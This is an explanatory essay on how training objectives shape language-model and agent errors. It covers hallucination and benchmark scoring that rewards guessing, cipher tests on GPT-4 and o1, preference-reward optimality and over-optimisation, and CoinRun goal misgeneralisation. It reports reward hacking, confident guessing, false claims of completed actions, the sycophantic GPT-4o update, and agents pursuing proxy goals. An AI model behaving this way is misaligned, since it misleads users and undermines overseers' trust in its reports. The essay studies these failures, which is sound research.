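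McCoy, Yao and colleagues found the expected pattern two years earlier in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, grouped by how often their names appear on the web. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the most-mentioned group and 23% for the least-mentioned. However, everyone on the list had a birthday on Wikipedia. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Wikipedia, as seems likely, the dates it got wrong were in its training data, and the theorem doesn't explain those errors. The theorem only gives a minimum error rate, which real models can exceed.

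Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their argument gives no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that the training text repeats, or on facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though a published article's title usually appears in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store all the titles. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered in ten trials that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. They class V3's miscount as a poor-model error, which Bottou and Bousquet's scheme would attribute to approximation or optimisation, since the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

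The theorem is thus partly an explanation after the fact, since people already knew that models invent things before anyone derived it from the loss. But it also separates the facts on which a calibrated model cannot avoid errors from those on which it can, and gives a rate for the unavoidable errors.

### What further training does to calibration and guessing

The theorem also implies that if a base model generates no errors even though some of the facts are unlearnable, δ must be large, which means the model is not calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build from a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be useless for predicting text.

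OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often its answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model to raise a reward instead of lowering next-token loss. Kalai and Vempala take this as a case of further training that reduced hallucination but worsened calibration. It only weakly supports their theorem, because a model can also lose calibration by becoming overconfident, which doesn't remove errors. They also note that their proof requires calibration over whole statements, which differs from calibration over the options A, B, C and D. Models from the 1980s that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

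The difference between base and tuned models still matters in practice. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a base model to correct the confidence of its tuned version, and applies the method to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Kalai and colleagues make a second prediction, from a different objective, test scores, that addresses why so many invented answers remain if further training can remove them. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this rule a guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average whenever it has any chance of being right. A random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench,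 gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented claim.

Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and a random birthday is worth about −0.99. With a threshold of 90% the penalty is nine points. (For 75% Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two, but their formula gives three.)

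The reasoning about the best strategy is sound, but it describes a model that is trying to maximise its test score. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and decide what to release, which influences models less directly than training on the benchmarks would. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't train the same model under both marking rules to see which rule leads to more guessing.

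### Ciphers that hide unlikely sentences

McCoy and colleagues predicted the system's behaviour from its training objective before they ran their tests. They compare the method to explaining an animal's memory by the problem it evolved to solve. For example, a bird species that lives on thousands of buried seeds remembers places better than a related species that buries few. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the approach as a "computational-level" analysis, which examines what problem a system has to solve, not how it solves it. Dennett's chess player predicts an opponent's moves in much the same way.

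Their main example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. People use it on web forums to hide spoilers. Each coded message has exactly one solution, and a reader who follows the rule will find it whether or not the message makes sense. A text predictor has in effect to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

where the first factor is how well the coded message fits a proposed solution, and the second is how likely the solution is as a piece of text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong solution and the second would not matter. In practice the model has only a rough idea of the first factor. Suppose the last word of a message decodes to "owl", and the model puts the coded letters at 20 times more likely to come from "owl" than from "own". If "own" is 1,000 times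 more likely than "owl" in that place, the model will still prefer "own" by 50 to 1.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service as their likely set. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with odd ones of the same length, and an unlikely set by shuffling the words in those sentences. GPT-4's accuracy fell in each of these tasks as the correct answer became less likely.

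| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a message in Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

For the last task the answers were single words, common or rare, which may be why the difference is smaller.

McCoy and colleagues also tested what kind of mistakes the models made, as well as how many. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, encoded the result and asked the models to decode it. Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the plausible word more often than the implausible one that was actually encoded. A bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". On rot-10, a cipher that hardly anyone uses,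 GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous saying unrelated to the message, once the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The choice of cipher mattered just as much. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but Julius Caesar used three, so web pages about ciphers often mention it. Sorting provided a control. The web mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

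### How a good average allows bad errors on rare inputs

A model can make such errors and still be close to the lowest possible next-token loss, because the loss is an average over all text and rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose that in one context out of every million, the model gives the right token a probability 22,000 times too low. This adds 10 nats to the loss in that context, but only 0.00001 nats to the average. The best base model is estimated to be about 0.08 nats per token above the lowest possible loss, which is 8,000 times as much, so nobody could detect the defect from the average loss.

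A model that is badly wrong on only one token in a million still makes 15 million such errors in a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

Training puts little pressure on the network to fix the defect. Fixing it completely would lower the average loss by only 0.00001 nats per token, and slightly better comma prediction might lower it as much. A network with limited capacity and limited training will tend to make the improvements that lower the loss across the most text. This is why a task's frequency on the web predicts a model's accuracy better than the task's difficulty for a person does.

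A small gap between a model's average loss and the floor limits how common large errors can be. If the average is 0.08 nats above the floor, the model can be 10 nats off in at most one context in 125. But this limit applies only to the mixture of text on which the loss was measured, and users choose their own inputs. If a user asks the model to decode 500 messages in rot-2, all 500 are of a kind that makes up only one in a million contexts in that mixture.

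The usual tests against designer intent can miss the problem too. McCoy and colleagues remark that a natural way to test rot-13 would be to encode ordinary sentences and check whether the model decodes them correctly. Ordinary sentences have high probability, so a model could pass this test and still fail to decode a password, a part number or a line of nonsense verse.

### Models trained on more than next-token loss

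After next-token training, OpenAI tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on instructions and human preferences, so their errors might come from that later stage. McCoy and colleagues accept that a complete analysis would cover both stages, but reply that next-token training is by far the longer one and conjecture that it does more to shape what a model is like.

The length of a training stage is not good evidence of its influence, since a comparatively short stage spoiled GPT-4's calibration. Running the same ciphers on a model before and after tuning would be a fairer test, but McCoy and colleagues tested only the tuned versions. Still, the details of the results support their account. It is hard to see why tuning on human preferences would make a model good at shifts of one and three but not two, whereas the contents of the web readily explain it.

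Another rival explanation is that any experienced reader would make some of these mistakes. McCoy and colleagues expect that people, too, would turn "owl" into "own", since experiments show that readers silently correct implausible sentences. They doubt that people who can decode a shift of three would be unable to decode a shift of two, but they did not run a comparison with people.

They also tried prompts that told the models to work step by step. Decoding accuracy rose substantially, but the models still did better on likely sentences and common shifts. This is consistent with their claim, which is only that some inputs are harder than others for these systems. GPT-4's own difficulty ratings did not reflect this. After each of 15 wrong answers on such tasks, they asked it to rate the difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

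OpenAI's o1 provided a stronger test because it was trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a long chain of reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tasks on the preview version. It did much better than the older models overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still rose with the likelihood of the message, from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

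How common a task was had become much less important. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare version of a task as on the common one. A difference reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking for lists in which every word began with the same letter. o1 scored 99.9% when forming a word from the second letters of other words and 100% when using the first letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also tended to reason for longer when the correct answer was unlikely.

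McCoy and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to consider every kind of optimisation that developers have applied to a system. They expect o1 to do well on puzzles with a definite method because of its reasoning training, and they use its next-token training to predict where it will still make mistakes. This is plausible, but it lets a forecaster attribute any success to one objective and any failure to the other. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume that it included a good deal of next-token prediction.

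Nobody appears to have published the same comparison of likely and unlikely answers for models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest tests used reasoning models from early 2025. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B messages in Caesar's cipher. R1 decoded its message, but only after long reasoning in which it repeatedly doubted the answer because it "does not make sense in English". This looks like the same bias towards likely text, which the model overcame by checking. When asked to encode a text with a shift of three, R1 worked out the steps correctly but then gave a wrong final answer. *CipherBank* (2025), a larger set of decryption problems, found many errors on names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so this fits the prediction, but it is not a controlled test.

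*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on translation tasks in invented languages, with made-up pronouns and rules such as building "grandfather" out of "before" said twice. The study searched eight training corpora for the words leading up to each answer and found that the most common continuation was usually not part of the correct answer. It takes the models' performance as evidence that they abstract from meaning and do not merely repeat word patterns. This is compatible with the findings of McCoy and colleagues, who never claimed that models cannot do rare tasks. A good predictor can also produce continuations it has not seen before, because when a prompt sets out the rules of a language, the most probable next word is the one that follows those rules.

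## A chat model measured against its preference reward

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant by tuning it to give answers that people prefer. They first use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it started. There is an exact formula for the optimum of this objective, so a chat model's optimality gap is precisely defined. However, the available measurements are rough and date from 2024. A smaller gap can also mean worse answers, because the reward captures only part of what the developers want.

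### Learning a reward from pairs of answers

It is hard to collect consistent marks for single answers, so developers show raters a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. To turn these choices into scores, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the rater prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training fits the reward model to the raters' choices with the same kind of loss as next-token prediction, but with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary.

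Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The raters' choices are also noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, collected agreement rates from several large projects. Raters agreed with each other 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in one project and 63% in another. A reward model that reproduced a typical rater's choices exactly would therefore conflict with the researchers' judgement on roughly a quarter to a third of pairs.

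### The optimal policy and the gap

If developers tuned a model for reward alone, the best possible result would be a model that gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward, and that a model which always writes the same poem is not what anyone wants. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting:

J(π) = average reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

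Here π is the policy, the tuned model viewed as a set of probabilities over complete answers to a prompt. Tuning started from the reference model π₀, usually a base model that developers have already trained on sample answers. β determines how much extra reward is needed to justify a given drift from π₀.

The policy with the highest J is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference model:

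J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π₀(y)]

= Σ π(y) [β log π\*(y) − β log π(y) + β log Z]

= β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum and the optimality gap of any other policy is β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Korbak and colleagues prove, for β = 1, that maximising J is equivalent to minimising this divergence. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the identity with β included. The formula for J contains a different KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

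For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers: a worse one with reward 0, which the reference model gives 80% of the time, and a better one with reward 1, which it gives 20% of the time. If β is 0.5, the reward multiplies the better answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, raising it from 0.2 to 1.48. The worse answer's weight stays at 0.8. After normalising, the optimal model gives the better answer about 65% of the time.

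| Policy | Chance of the better answer (= average reward) | Penalty | J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Partly tuned model | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.023 |
| Optimum | 0.65 | 0.237 | 0.412 | 0 |
| Always the better answer | 1.00 | 0.805 | 0.195 | 0.216 |

The policy with the highest reward has the lowest J in the table, lower than the untuned model's. The optimum, which has the highest J, still gives the worse answer 35% of the time. If the reference model matches how often people write each answer, the optimum's loss on their text is 0.42 nats per answer higher than the reference model's. A chat model that was optimal for its preference-tuning objective would therefore have moved away from the lowest next-token loss. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after tuning.

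The optimum gives the better answer more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 23% of the time when β is 5. Doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. Calling a chat model near-optimal for its preference reward therefore requires specifying the reward, β and the reference model. The reward gap is easier to interpret because the Bradley-Terry formula relates it to raters' choices. If two answers differ in reward by 0.023, raters prefer the better one 50.6% of the time.

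### How far real models fall short

Nobody can compute the gap of a real chat model directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Sampling answers from the reference model gives an estimate, but when β is small the sum may depend mostly on rare answers with very high rewards, which the sample will probably miss. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, avoided the problem by comparing answers in pairs, since Z cancels when one divides one optimal probability by another:

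π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

Here α is the share of raters who prefer A. In the example above, 73% of raters prefer the better answer, so α/(1 − α) is 2.7. Raising this to the power 1/β = 2 and multiplying by the reference ratio of one to four gives 1.85, or 65 to 35 again. If β were 1, the ratio would be 0.68, and even a perfectly tuned model would give the worse answer a higher probability.

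Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher probability to the answer that most raters preferred. They used the formula to calculate the optimal policy's ranking accuracy and compared it with that of four chat models on a public set of preferences. The optimal policy's accuracy depends on β, so they computed it for a range of β values, and the table shows the median.

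| Model | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal | Accuracy, unadjusted | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The models fall short of the ideal by between 19 and 59 percentage points. Length explains part of the unadjusted shortfall. Raters usually prefer the longer answer, but a longer text has a lower probability because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. Adjusting for length raises the models to slightly better than chance, but it isn't clear how a model could generate text from the adjusted probabilities.

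These figures show that the four models had not reached the optimum, but they don't measure the gap in J. In the two-answer example, a policy that gives the better answer 49% of the time has a ranking accuracy of 0% and a gap of 0.026, while one that gives it 51% of the time has a ranking accuracy of 100% and a gap of 0.020. The ideal also assumes that tuning used the preferences of the people who rated the test pairs, who may differ from those whose choices shaped these models.

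Chen and colleagues explicitly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that early in tuning it rises with the win rate, which is how often judges prefer a model's answers to a rival's, but that the two measures move in opposite directions once the model has moved far from the reference model. A model can evidently learn to write answers that people like without learning to rank answers that someone else wrote.

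They trace the shortfall to the reference models, which already rank many pairs wrongly. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In theory DPO has the same optimum as tuning with a reward model, but in practice it rarely reverses a wrong ranking. They prove that even a mild error in the reference model can be very hard for DPO to correct.

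More data would not necessarily close the gap. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and examines networks that cannot represent their targets. If only the language model is too limited, tuning with a reward model still finds the best policy the network can represent, whereas DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, tuning with it may miss the optimal policy, which DPO can still reach. The second case is realistic because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the model they tune. In 2022, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to tune a language model with 175 billion.

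The models that Chen and colleagues tested have about 7 billion parameters each and date from 2023 and early 2024. No one seems to have repeated the measurement on newer models, so it is unknown how close current chat models come to their preference optimum.

### What reward models reward

How well a chat model serves its developers depends on what the reward model has learned from the raters. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write marking rubrics. They rewarded it when a second model that followed the rubric made the same choices as a given reward model. The rubric then describes in readable terms what the reward model favours.

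They did this for two reward models. The first learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and its best rubrics rewarded concrete results such as code or lists, even if they contained "minor inaccuracies". This model also rewarded a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise, and it seemed to penalise refusing to guess. The second learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and it penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. A third reward model, which scored the look of web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

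Sodhi and colleagues conclude that "human preferences are not automatically human intent". The rubrics for ordinary users were only about 76% accurate on new pairs, and the two groups of raters saw different prompts. But a reward that favours confident guesses adds to the incentive that next-token training and benchmarks already create for a chat model to invent a birthday.

Length is the best-known spurious feature, meaning one that raises the reward without making the answer better. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with three strengths of penalty and four training runs for each. The results below compare no penalty with the strongest one.

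| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Its stated confidence also became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the tuning alone did not cause these changes.

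Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging adds length and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But the penalty could have had the same effect even if the reward model's scores did not depend on confidence, because hedges are easy to cut. The practical problem is the same in both cases.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reliably catch such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so the same reward pushes different reference models towards different answers, and the fixed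 set doesn't show which answers those will be. The remedy is to tune a model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measure several features of the results. Among 30 published works on reducing such biases, they found none that reported enough to establish success. Twelve showed that true quality improved in the tuned model but didn't track the other features that might have changed.

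They also tested a published method of correcting for length. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But within single prompts, the four strongest reward models then tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them this effect of length was stronger than the one before the correction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

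OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

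OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

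Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users had responded well. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

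The live comparison could not have been an independent check. OpenAI says such comparisons look at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, their preferences between answers and how much they use the product. The company had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the reward. A good result therefore confirmed that the model had improved on the new training objective, but gave little evidence of whether it had improved on what OpenAI intended. That intent was unusually explicit, because OpenAI's published specification for its models' behavior discourages sycophancy.

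OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no reward scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs signal contributed or how close either version came to its optimum. Its account suggests that the objective changed, more than that the old one was optimised harder. Someone who knew only OpenAI's specification would have predicted a less sycophantic model. Knowing about the new signal, and that users tend to reward agreement, would have given them reason to expect what happened. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

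### When a smaller gap makes the answers worse

Optimising a fixed reward more thoroughly can also move a model away from what its developers want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A reference model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. People would find these answers acceptable in 90%, 60% and 40% of cases respectively. The reward model correctly scores the good answer above the middling one, but a spurious feature gives the bad answer the highest reward. Rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 fit this description and lead to the following optimal policies.

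| Policy | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| Optimum for β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| Optimum for β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

At first, tuning mostly moves probability from the middling answer to the good one, because the bad answer is too rare to have much effect. As the penalty weakens, the bad answer's higher reward outweighs its rarity. All three tuned policies have a gap of zero for their own value of β, but their acceptability ranges from 82% to 47%. If a developer sets β to 0.02, a model that behaves like the optimum for β = 0.1 has a gap of 0.046 on that developer's objective, and closing the gap would reduce acceptability from 82% to 47%.

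Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure it carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They used its choices to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

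As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In reinforcement learning they adjusted the language model itself, and in best-of-n sampling they left it alone, generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

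best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

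They also varied the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this. A larger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model, but no higher gold reward. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the choice of β can affect whether a model stops before or after the peak in gold reward, but cannot raise the peak, and finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward used in training.

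The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation moves the model towards, as with the rare bad answer in the table. Random error is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal spread, the gold reward still rises, by half as much as the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which the proxy is too high by the same amount for every answer and selecting by it does no harm.

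The curve can therefore have different shapes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned from rubrics for medical questions. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy showed no initial improvement in the early measurements. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% as its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. By the end of training, it had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

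Training without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold reward. Correcting for length did not help and may have made the decline worse.

More preference data raises the limit on what tuning can achieve, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of the gold reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit for an idealised version, in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

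gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer who raises K beyond the logarithm gains no true reward and risks over-optimising. When data is the constraint, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. The gold reward was again a model's score, so neither study measured the point at which human raters would notice a decline.

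Another approach is to collect new judgements during tuning and retrain the reward model on them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested this with a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the reward back into line with the expert, but the language model over-optimised the new reward within 200 steps every time. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments withstood over-optimisation considerably better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated rounds of human feedback slow over-optimisation but bring smaller gains each time.

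## A game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was what they wanted it to do, and it learned to do so reliably. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Its training score hadn't shown the problem because the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

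### The coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game with procedurally generated levels. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or running out of time ends the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen.

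In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. An agent got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal.

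In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them. The coin often lies in the way, so a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right still collected it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoids hazards. In one level, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever while the coin lies in plain view behind it.

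Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a different baseline, an agent that could not see the coin, and found that their agents missed the coin less often. The coin may therefore have influenced the agents' path somewhat, though not enough to make them turn back for it.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the number of test levels in which the agent missed the coin and went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

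Other games needed more variety in training. In one, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. At test time, the mouse went to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues let the training cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

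### Three objectives with the same score

Suppose an agent gets to the end of 98% of its training levels. It therefore collects the coin in 98% of them and earns 98% of the possible reward. Its optimality gap is the same 2 percentage points for the training objective (reward), the designer intent (collect the coin) and the proxy goal (get to the right-hand end). The agent can be near-optimal for all three in training, and no score computed on those levels can distinguish them.

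Training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped the agent learn to collect the coin instead of running right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with enough levels and training time, its algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for every CoinRun level. The levels vary in terrain and enemies, so an agent has to learn skills that work anywhere, but the coin is always in the same place. Even the paper's stated goal, to collect "the single coin that lies at the end of the level", does not specify what an agent should do if the coin is somewhere else.

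Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of this situation. Let S be the set of conditions available in training, each of them a probability distribution over what the agent may meet. The training environment is ambiguous between two objectives U and U′ if

the set of policies optimal for U under σ = the set of policies optimal for U′ under σ, for every σ in S

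The ambiguity is harmless if the two objectives also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that U′ "substantially diverges" from U, meaning that in at least one possible condition, inside or outside training, every policy that is best for U′ is very poor for U. CoinRun meets both requirements, at least approximately, where U is collecting the coin and U′ is reaching the right-hand end.

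They then prove that if the environment is ambiguous in this way and a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, the method may output one that pursues U′ in new conditions. They are mainly concerned with question-answering systems, where true answers and answers that an evaluator would accept can be the same throughout training.

The proof is short because it assumes that the training method does not favour any optimal agent over another, which nearly gives the conclusion. Real training methods do have preferences. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour goals that depend on simpler features, or that offer feedback more often than the intended goal does. For example, "right" is the same direction on every screen, but a network has to learn to recognise a coin. The theorem shows that something other than the training reward must determine which goal an agent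 learns.

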